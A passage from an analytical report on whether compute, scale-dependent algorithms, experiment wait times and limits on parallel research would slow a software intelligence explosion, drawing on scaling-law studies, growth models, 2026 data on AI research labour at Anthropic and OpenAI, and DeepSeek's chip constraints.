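Here C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no text is fully predictable. Loss minus E falls along a straight line with steepness α when plotted against C on logarithmic axes. Researchers extend this line to forecast the loss of a run with a thousand times the compute.

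Comparing two methods requires a scaling line for each. If the lines are parallel, the better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size, so one small test is enough. Summarising progress as a single multiplier on compute assumes parallel lines, a simplification that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges.

If one line is steeper, the saving changes with size, and a method can be better in small models but worse in large ones. Filtering poor text out of the training data may be an example. According to a paper cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, filtering helps when compute is limited, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Training by trial and error seems to work better in large models. A very small model almost never solves a task, so it has almost no successes to learn from, and a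 method that would work well in a large model looks useless.

### The Transformer and the LSTM

Before 2017, many language models used the LSTM, a design that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which relies on attention, then replaced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs to find the sources of the past decade's efficiency gains, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and the final experiments took three days on eight chips.

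They began with ablations, in which they swapped out one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function, the encoding of word positions and the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters. Most of these components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction given by multiplying the separate effects.

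Next they varied model size. The Transformer's α was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the lines to 2017 compute levels gives a factor of 77. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an α of 0.089, so later refinements seem to have changed the slope very little.

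Extending the lines to 2023 compute levels, about 10^22 operations, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 8.5 of these, a correction to the scaling laws for 1.9, and everything else for 1.4. The first two changes, which help more at larger scale, account for about 88 percent of the doublings. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same decade of progress may have produced only a 20-fold gain for a model trained with 10^16 operations.

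The total is uncertain because the largest tests were around a hundred thousand times smaller than the runs it describes. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent, while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. More tuning might also have improved the LSTM. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in each of these variations. Forethought suspects that the scale-dependent share is even larger, because newer papers find that the gains from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted those gains as a constant factor of two.

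### What a wrong extrapolation costs

Extrapolating from small runs led researchers to scaling laws that later had to be corrected. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used small runs to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. They recommended spending most of it on a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

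Later researchers traced the 2020 error to the small size of the runs, an incomplete parameter count, and a warm-up phase of the same length in every run. Following the 2020 advice would take about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 operations, 3.7 times at 2023 levels, and more than 40 times at 10^25, according to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues that assumes the 2022 law is exactly right. The miscount and the warm-up were mistakes in method, so more careful researchers might have avoided much of the error without larger runs.

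### Did the big advances need big experiments?

A method that helps more at large scale can still be easy to discover at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute would make such methods harder to find, since their benefits may look modest in small tests. Yet they measured the Transformer's steeper slope with three days of work on eight chips, although they had the advantage of knowing in advance which design would win.

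Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several methods in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows how many times less compute each method needed than the baseline to reach the same loss. A figure below 1 means the method needed more.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
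| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Someone who had tried sparse attention only in the smaller model would probably have dropped it. Sanderson and colleagues call the first three rows "compute-independent", meaning useful at every scale, but the combined gain from those three fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes and shortened training runs are not enough to establish a trend. The sparse attention result is also hard to interpret, because the larger model reached a lower loss with sparse attention than without it, which should have put the figure above 1.

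Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the preprint, drew a stronger conclusion in an article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He wrote that the largest past advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate", and that perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain came from methods that work best at scale. The preprint only classifies methods by the scale at which they help most, and allows that researchers may often have first identified them in small experiments.

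A commenter on Josephson's article estimated that researchers originally found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention with about 10^19 operations each, some seven orders of magnitude less than the largest training runs of 2025. For an intelligence explosion, small experiments need to predict large gains, and the preprint did not test whether they can. Multi-query attention, for example, mainly saves memory when a trained model runs, and researchers can calculate that saving without a large experiment. The commenter granted that the methods companies now keep secret may be much harder to predict. Large single advances are also probably easier to spot than typical ones, so these three methods may be unrepresentative.

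*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced 36 methods found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Together, all the models in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in half a day at full speed. About half of the 36 methods needed less compute than training GPT-2. Nine needed almost none, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, though testing some of those required many chips for a short time.

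The compute in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out the nine that used almost none. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of about 4.1-fold a year for the compute used to train notable models. The experiments therefore shrank by nearly 40 percent a year relative to training runs. If useful experiments had to be a fixed fraction of the largest run, the two growth rates would have been the same.

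This favours the critic, but only on discovering new methods. Barnett counted successful, published experiments, so he missed failed attempts, the secret work of closed companies, and many of the later runs that confirmed a method at larger scale. A company about to commit its whole cluster for three months would want that confirmation. He also measured how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed.

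### Do only near-frontier experiments count?

When the largest training runs grow faster than the total supply of compute, fewer near-frontier experiments are possible. Davidson pointed out that the largest runs had grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If only near-frontier experiments were informative, the shortage of them should have slowed algorithmic progress over the past decade, but he thought it had not.

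A participant in the online discussion of his note replied that a single company can keep the number of near-frontier experiments it runs constant by spending more. Suppose it trains a model for $1 million and spends another $500,000 on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run. If its next model costs $100 million, it can spend $50 million on another 500 experiments of the same relative size. We would then expect steady progress even if near-frontier experiments are essential. Fewer companies could afford them, so the worldwide total might still fall.

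Davidson answered that training runs had grown faster than total compute within companies too. He thought the largest run in 2015 would have taken far less than 10 percent of OpenAI's compute and that this was no longer true by 2025, but he wasn't confident.

The findings on scale weaken Davidson's argument in another way. Efficiency relative to an old method can keep rising without any new discoveries, because companies use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers if mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought, working from an earlier version of their results, estimated that efficiency had doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months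 for models trained with a constant 10^18 operations. Steady measured progress could therefore hide a slowdown in discovery. The same problem affects estimates of the returns to research.

Josephson also replied to Davidson, but conceded much of his argument. He suggested that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips are probably informative enough to find promising methods without constant frontier-sized runs. Such experiments are small for a leading company but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. It is still disputed whether the necessary size must keep growing, and by how much.

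### Freezing the frontier

A company with a fixed stock of chips can't run more near-frontier experiments by buying more compute. It could instead try the workaround that Whitfill and Wu thought possible, which is to hold the frontier at today's level of capability while experiments come to need less compute.

Suppose a company needs 1,000 units of compute to train its best model, a useful test takes 1 percent of that, and it has 1,000 units a month for testing. It can run 100 tests a month. Then better algorithms double its efficiency. If the company uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same 1,000 units, a useful test still takes 10 units, so it can still run only 100 a month. If it instead keeps its best model at today's capability, training takes 500 units and a test takes 5, so it can run 200 a month. After five doublings of efficiency, it could run 3,200 a month.

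The drawback is that the company would be choosing methods by their performance at one level of capability. It would miss methods that help only in more capable models, and might adopt some whose advantage fades, as the gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding did in the tests by Sanderson and colleagues. After ten doublings, returning to full-sized runs would mean training a model with about 1,000 times the effective compute of the frozen one. The 2020 scaling law was off by an extra factor of three over a much shorter distance, from 10^20 operations to the levels of 2023.

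A company could reduce this risk by scaling up in stages. It might freeze for three doublings, train one model with about eight times the effective compute, compare the result with its forecast and then freeze again. This would keep most of the extra tests and shorten the extrapolations, but each check would require a large run.

The company with frozen compute might also run out of good ideas sooner. Another commenter on Josephson's article argued that if most advances help more at larger scale, progress has depended on scaling up, and returns would diminish much faster once compute stopped growing. Forethought says this is possible, but so is the opposite, because today's scale may have made many previously worthless methods useful and researchers have had little time to explore them.

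### What AI researchers would have to do better

To rely on small runs, AI researchers would first have to measure slopes more carefully than people usually do. This takes a lot of tuning, because a badly tuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) at eleven model sizes for every architecture. Their LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with settings recommended in 2017, and 5.9 when they removed dropout, one of those settings. This work needs many short runs and much patience, so abundant AI labour should help.

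Smaller gains require more precise forecasts. With the slopes measured here, an error of 0.001 in α shifts a forecast for a run 100,000 times larger by roughly 10 to 20 percent in compute. That hardly matters for an advance as large as the Transformer. But Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies frequently find gains of about 1.2-fold and only occasionally find gains of about tenfold. The same error could hide a 1.2-fold gain entirely. Researchers would also have to predict how small gains combine, since in Gundlach and colleagues' tests the combined saving was little more than a third of what multiplying the individual savings would give.

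Better curve-fitting won't help predict abilities that small models lack. To predict those, AI researchers would need to understand why a method works, or invent a small task that shows how a large model will behave. They would also need to predict useful performance, not just loss. Commenters on Josephson's article noted that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller, but one commenter had heard a rumour that GPT-4.5 was disappointing to use despite reaching a good loss.

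Some evidence suggests that AI systems could learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which language models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They still call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, because experiments with little compute may reveal little about the frontier. Predicting across a large jump in scale is also harder to practise than predicting the next small experiment, because checking each prediction requires a large run.

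## How far do waiting time and limits on parallel work hold back fast researchers?

A large training run takes weeks, and adding chips can't always shorten it. Total compute limits how many experiments a company can run in a year, while the running time of each experiment limits how many times that year the company can learn from a result and act on it. A company with enormous data centres could test a thousand attention rules at once, but if the next design depends on the results, even the fastest researchers have to wait for them.

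Suppose one round of research takes 14 days. An experiment runs for 10 days, and a researcher spends the other 4 studying the result, designing the next experiment and writing its code.

| | Running | Labour | Whole round | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 days | 4 days | 14 days | 1× |
| Labour 10 times as fast | 10 days | 0.4 days | 10.4 days | 1.35× |
| Infinitely fast labour | 10 days | 0 | 10 days | 1.4× |
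| Half the running time | 5 days | 4 days | 9 days | 1.6× |
| Infinitely fast labour and half the running time | 5 days | 0 | 5 days | 2.8× |

Halving the running time helps more than making labour infinitely fast. A better researcher might halve it by ending runs early or by finding a way to answer the same question with a smaller test. The last factor of two in the table therefore comes from the researcher's capability rather than speed.

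Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law. If a share s of the original time can't shrink, the whole job can't go more than 1/s times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI, where the share that can't shrink is the part of a task new enough to need human judgement. If that part is 10 percent, the limit is a tenfold speed-up. Better AI systems might take over some of the judgement, but the experiment would still take ten days.

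An AI system doing research can spend most of its time waiting. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a single agent worked on one model-design problem for several weeks, and about 90 percent of that time went on training or queueing for chips. An infinitely fast agent would have made the project only 1.1 times as fast. The 90 percent figure comes from one run and combines waiting time with limits on parallel work, since more chips would have shortened the queue but not necessarily the training.

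The limit of 1.4 in the example applies to a chain of experiments in which each needs the previous result. A researcher with several unrelated projects can work on one while another runs. Abundant AI labour could also prepare fifty variants for each ten-day round instead of two, if there were enough chips to run them all. But only about 36 ten-day rounds fit in a year, and Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion requires about 17 doublings of efficiency. If the advances had to build on one another, efficiency would have to double about every two rounds to achieve this within a year.

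### Buying time with chips

A language model trains in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the model's parameters and combine their results. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so it can't begin until the current step finishes.

Suppose a run on 1,000 chips has 86,400 steps of 10 seconds each, or 10 days in all. In each step, 8 seconds go on arithmetic that extra chips could share, and 2 seconds go on exchanging data and other work that they couldn't. The table shows what more chips would do. (The numbers are invented, and in practice the data exchange may take longer as chips are added.)

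| Chips | Running time | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 10,000 chip-days |
| 2,000 | 6 days | 12,000 chip-days |
| 4,000 | 4 days | 16,000 chip-days |
| 8,000 | 3 days | 24,000 chip-days |

No number of chips would bring the run below 2 days. A company could enlarge the batches so that training takes fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size, extra text improves each step very little.

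With a fixed stock of chips, a company can shorten each run by giving it more chips, but it then completes fewer runs in a given time. A company with 4,000 chips could run four experiments side by side in 10 days, or one after another, each on all the chips, in 16 days. Running them one after another lets each experiment make use of the earlier results. This plan suits fast researchers better than slow ones, because four days of human work between experiments would lengthen it from 16 days to 28.

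A company can also avoid waiting by starting possible follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need. If each experiment has three possible outcomes, each calling for a different follow-up, running two rounds at once takes 4 experiments instead of 2, and running three at once takes 13 instead of 3. The number of experiments grows too quickly for this to save more than a round or two of waiting, unless researchers can predict most outcomes.

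Some computations can't be split into parts that run in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples such as simulating physical systems and making a sequence of decisions. This limit probably matters more as companies train models by trial and error on long tasks, since a model has to take the early steps of a task before it can try the later ones. Faster chips or shorter tasks would help, but more chips would only let the model attempt more tasks at once.

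### Waiting for the next model

The longest wait is usually for a new frontier model, which takes about three months to train. In Forethought's report on automating AI research, Eth and Davidson treat this wait as a separate obstacle from fixed compute. If each generation of AI researchers can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, the feedback loop of AI improving AI will be slow however good the ideas are.

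They suggest that companies could get around it by relying on scaffolding and other improvements that need little training, or by finding ways to modify parts of an existing model. Companies could also use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute.

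If every run were shorter than the last by the same proportion, any number of runs would fit within a fixed total time. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, the total would stay below 20 months. At 75 percent, it would stay below 8 months. Real runs would eventually reach a minimum length, but even a one-week minimum would allow 52 successive runs a year.

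Eth and Davidson add that companies can partly choose how long a training run lasts. During an intelligence explosion, a model would soon be out of date, so companies would have a strong reason to finish training early. They also admit that efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make AI researchers better, and that this could end the acceleration.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson roughly estimated that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the training run also has to take half as long. A company can achieve that with a sixth doubling, which lets it train an equally good model with half the compute, so the acceleration takes only about 20 percent longer. In a more extreme scenario, where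 one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are needed and the acceleration takes twice as long.

This calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. Davidson also built a simple model in which AI suddenly takes over research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before progress in the model becomes infinite. In reality, progress would reach some other limit first.

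| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but this is only partly due to waiting. In the model, retraining also takes half of the compute, all of which would otherwise go to research. Halving the research compute would double the time by itself, which explains nearly the whole delay when the first run takes 30 days. With 100-day runs, waiting multiplies the time by a further 1.6 to 1.8 or so.

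Davidson concludes that retraining would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, and that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes three months when the explosion begins. He says the delay could be much longer if companies can't split training across enough chips. On the other hand, he bases his 20 percent figure on research and training taking turns, although a company can look for better algorithms while its next model trains.

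### How many researchers can work at once?

A million AI researchers might achieve much less than you would expect from their number, partly because they have to wait for experiments and partly because they may duplicate each other's work. Unlike a second batch of robots, a second discovery of the same algorithm adds almost nothing.

Growth models usually account for limits on parallel work with a parallelisation penalty, an exponent λ on research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4, so doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. A thousand times as many researchers would make it 178 times as fast, and a million times as many about 32,000 times as fast. Because the penalty is the same for every doubling, these models set no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress.

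Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to double its productivity. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With today's tools, no number of engineers could finish in ten minutes.

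He therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once, and so do the agent teams that Anthropic has developed. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for using them in parallel. In symbols, one can write this as

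effective research = min(R, P)

R is the amount of research input, and P is the amount the company can use at once. With a constant penalty, the speed of progress is proportional to R^λ for all R. With Trammell's assumption, it is proportional to min(R, P)^λ, so increasing R above P adds nothing. This is the strictest form of such a limit, and in reality the gains from increasing R would probably shrink gradually.

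P is a ceiling, but unlike the ceiling in the CES function it can rise while compute stays fixed, because researchers can also work on better coordination and better simulators. What happens after automation depends on how fast it rises. Trammell describes three cases:

1. P grows at least as fast as R. The limit then makes no difference, and any explosion happens as the usual models predict.
2. P grows more slowly than R, but faster than the technological frontier. There is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
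3. P grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating, so there is no singularity.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effective research as the one before. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a month, P equals R at the start, and λ is 1.

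| Growth in P per doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 0.75 | 4 months |
| 1.7-fold | 0.88 | 7.5 months |
| 1.5-fold | 1 | 17 months |
| 1.3-fold | 1.15 | 5.6 years |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. Progress becomes infinite after 4 months in the first row and after 8.5 months in the second, but never in the third. In the last row, P grows too slowly to sustain even steady growth, so progress slows down. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on a fairly small difference in how quickly AI researchers learn to work together.

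Trammell gives no numbers and writes that the question has "barely been studied". He thinks P has usually been large enough in the past that research inputs were the scarcer of the two. AI researchers might also start with a large advantage over people, because copies can share code, experiment logs and everything they have read, without years of training.

That advantage could delay the limit for a long time. In the third row, R outgrows P by a third with each doubling. If the company could initially use ten times as many researchers as it had, the limit would start to matter after 8 doublings. If it could use a thousand times as many, that would happen only after 24, beyond the 17 in Davidson's definition. But the switch to AI researchers could itself multiply the workforce by a thousand or more, using up all of this spare capacity at once.

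Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time, and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. In the paper behind his post, he also suggests studying the speedrun's history. Improvements that work independently of each other could have been found at the same time, but those that work only in combination probably had to come in order. Both tests seem practical, though they can reveal little about waiting for large experiments, because a speedrun training run takes only a minute and a half.

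The limit applies to the number of researchers, not their ability. Trammell expects each AI system to become more capable as well, and thinks companies could make their AI researchers think less alike. Copies of today's systems share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### A logarithm for experiments in series

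Davidson had considered a similar limit in the online discussion of his note on compute bottlenecks. If researchers have to do experiments in order and can't speed them up past some point, progress depends on how many they can do in a day. He suggested that the result might look something like

AI progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

where L is research labour and E is the number of near-frontier experiments. He meant the gains from extra research to be roughly proportional at first and then to shrink so much that a tenfold speed-up would be almost out of reach.

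Taken literally, the formula gives a good deal of progress with no research at all, because log(1000) is well above zero. Subtracting log(1000) fixes this and leaves log(1 + X/1000), where X stands for L^0.5 × E^0.5. The effect of more labour then depends on how large X is today:

| X today | 100 times less labour | A million times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6× slower | 48× faster |
| 1,000 | 7.3× slower | 10× faster |
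| 10,000 | 3.5× slower | 3.8× faster |

Davidson didn't believe in this limit, partly because one has to cherry-pick the constant for research to gain a lot between the company of slow aliens and today's OpenAI, but only a little between OpenAI and superintelligence. The table supports this argument. If X is 100, the gains ahead are still large, and if it is 10,000, even a company with a hundredth of the labour would be only 3.5 times slower.

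He also thought that the formula leaves too little room for better and faster experiments. He added that if it held in other sciences, more research would become useless past some point, and that this had never happened in practice. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because other sciences have grown over decades, while their tools and organisation improved too. None has had a thousandfold increase in researchers within months, so Trammell's model can explain their history and still predict a limit for AI.

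Davidson accepted that having to run experiments one after another would slow progress to some extent. He also pointed out that the critic's historical argument doesn't address this limit, because the enormous growth in compute since 2012 shows that researchers found uses for more chips, not that they could have got each result sooner.

### What speed can replace

One very fast researcher is a good substitute for many slower ones, because working alone avoids the coordination problems that Trammell describes. A fast researcher also has far more time to think while an experiment runs. Someone working at 30 times human speed could do 300 days of human work during a ten-day run, enough to write the code for every likely follow-up and perhaps to find a shorter test for the next round.

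Unless she finds such a test, she still has to wait the ten days. How much waiting limits her speed depends on the kind of research. In the 14-day example, thinking 30 times as fast as a person lets her finish a chain of experiments only 1.4 times as fast. Runs are much shorter on the NanoGPT speedrun, where METR's agents started from one that took 86 seconds. If each test there also required work that would take a person an hour, she would finish a chain of tests about 18 times as fast as a person.

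Fast researchers and short experiments are therefore complements. One participant in the discussion with Davidson pointed out that if a computer could finish any experiment in a nanosecond, only researchers who responded just as quickly could make full use of it. AI researchers' speed will become more valuable if they manage to shorten experiments, but they will spend most of their time waiting if the experiments that matter keep taking weeks.

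## Has AI labour made up for scarce compute so far?

No company has multiplied its AI labour while its stock of chips stayed the same, which would be the cleanest test. The existing cases test only part of the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have added both a great deal of AI labour and more chips. American export controls have forced Chinese developers to work with fewer chips, but those developers haven't had unusually abundant labour.

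### AI labour at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It published the figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At the level below, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Over 90 percent of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

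Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make them, so they aren't an independent measure. They also don't show how much labour Anthropic gained. Suppose the work that Claude leads takes hardly any human time, the 64 percent at the next level down takes half as much as before, and the rest takes as much as ever. The same staff could then do about 2.4 times as much work. (The halving is invented.)

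OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June 2026, AI agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used over $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, or roughly $150,000 a year.

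An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The companies probably count agents differently too. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. If that was true around the clock, they worked the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Anthropic would then need about 29,000 researchers to match OpenAI's ratio, far more than it has.

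### How much faster has progress become?

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose quickly over the summer and autumn of 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. In September it still found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. That month, in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5-fold or more, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and in a later assessment of Haiku 5.5 it estimated 1.7-fold.

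From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but warned that this share was very uncertain.

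METR said the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the evidence well, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed on some points. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

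More compute might also explain faster progress. An earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two*, suggested that the model's large improvement might have come from its size, and that progress could slow again afterwards. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

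That rules out only one kind of compute. Experimental compute may have grown faster than before. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's total spending on compute was about five times its 2025 average, although much of this paid for serving customers. Still, the stock of chips available to Anthropic's researchers was not fixed, so their progress can't show what AI labour would achieve if it were.

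METR's figure also measures progress in capabilities, which depends on training compute as well as on software. If training compute kept contributing at the old pace, software must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, compute still contributes 0.5 when the total rises from 1 to 1.9, and software's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.4. AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, so without AI, software would have contributed 0.68. On these assumptions, AI roughly doubled the pace of software research. The ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, give factors of 1.4 and 2.8.

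### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain from Claude Mythos 5. If labour really rose twelvefold and software research only doubled in speed, something other than labour limited the speedup.

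METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered them with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor judges of this kind of gain. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower.

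The table shows how much research would speed up under the CES function for three guesses about AI's contribution to labour, with γ at 0.5 and compute fixed.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× (the illustration from Anthropic's index) | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 4.1× (OpenAI's agent days counted as human days) | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 12× (the estimates by Anthropic's staff) | 1.8× | 2.6× | 3.5× |

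A doubling of research speed fits a σ of 1 if AI has multiplied labour by four, or a σ of about 0.57 if it has multiplied labour by twelve. The range of 1.4 to 2.8 derived from METR's estimate is compatible with every entry except the last. So a company couldn't work out σ without a much better measure of its labour, even if it knew exactly how much faster its research had become. If labour has grown only as much as in the first two rows, it is also too early to see a ceiling.

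Some evidence suggests that compute limits research. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to training and experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59 percent in a week. Researchers offset about 85 percent of the fall by using more chips for other models. They evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if experiments were waiting for compute, but we can't tell from this how much the replacement experiments were worth. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, after both coding agents and OpenAI's supply of compute had grown.

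In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggests watching the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. He thought prices might already be rising. But growing demand from customers also raises prices.

Other evidence points to people as the bottleneck. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. More chips would do little to help a company whose reviewers can't keep up. AI has also relieved some human bottlenecks. OpenAI's agents now troubleshoot research infrastructure so well that fewer researchers ask colleagues for help, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

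The AI labour may also be weaker than its quantity suggests. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and METR concluded that AI still contributes to Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. If an agent does the easy nine tenths of a project and a person has to do the rest, the agent's running time greatly overstates the research labour the company has gained.

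The delay between research labour and its results could also explain much of the difference. METR's estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Researchers must have chosen at least part of their design months earlier, with help from weaker AI systems. The twelvefold estimate is from October, and any progress from that labour will appear mostly in later models. Comparing 12 with 2 therefore compares labour in one period with progress in another.

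METR was best placed to judge these explanations, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. The finding is good evidence that compute won't soon stop Anthropic's progress. However, Anthropic keeps getting more chips, so the finding is poor evidence about a software intelligence explosion, which by definition has to happen with existing chips.

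### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanges data with other chips more slowly, but the United States restricted that chip too in October 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, training took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million H100-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. V3 matched or beat that model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

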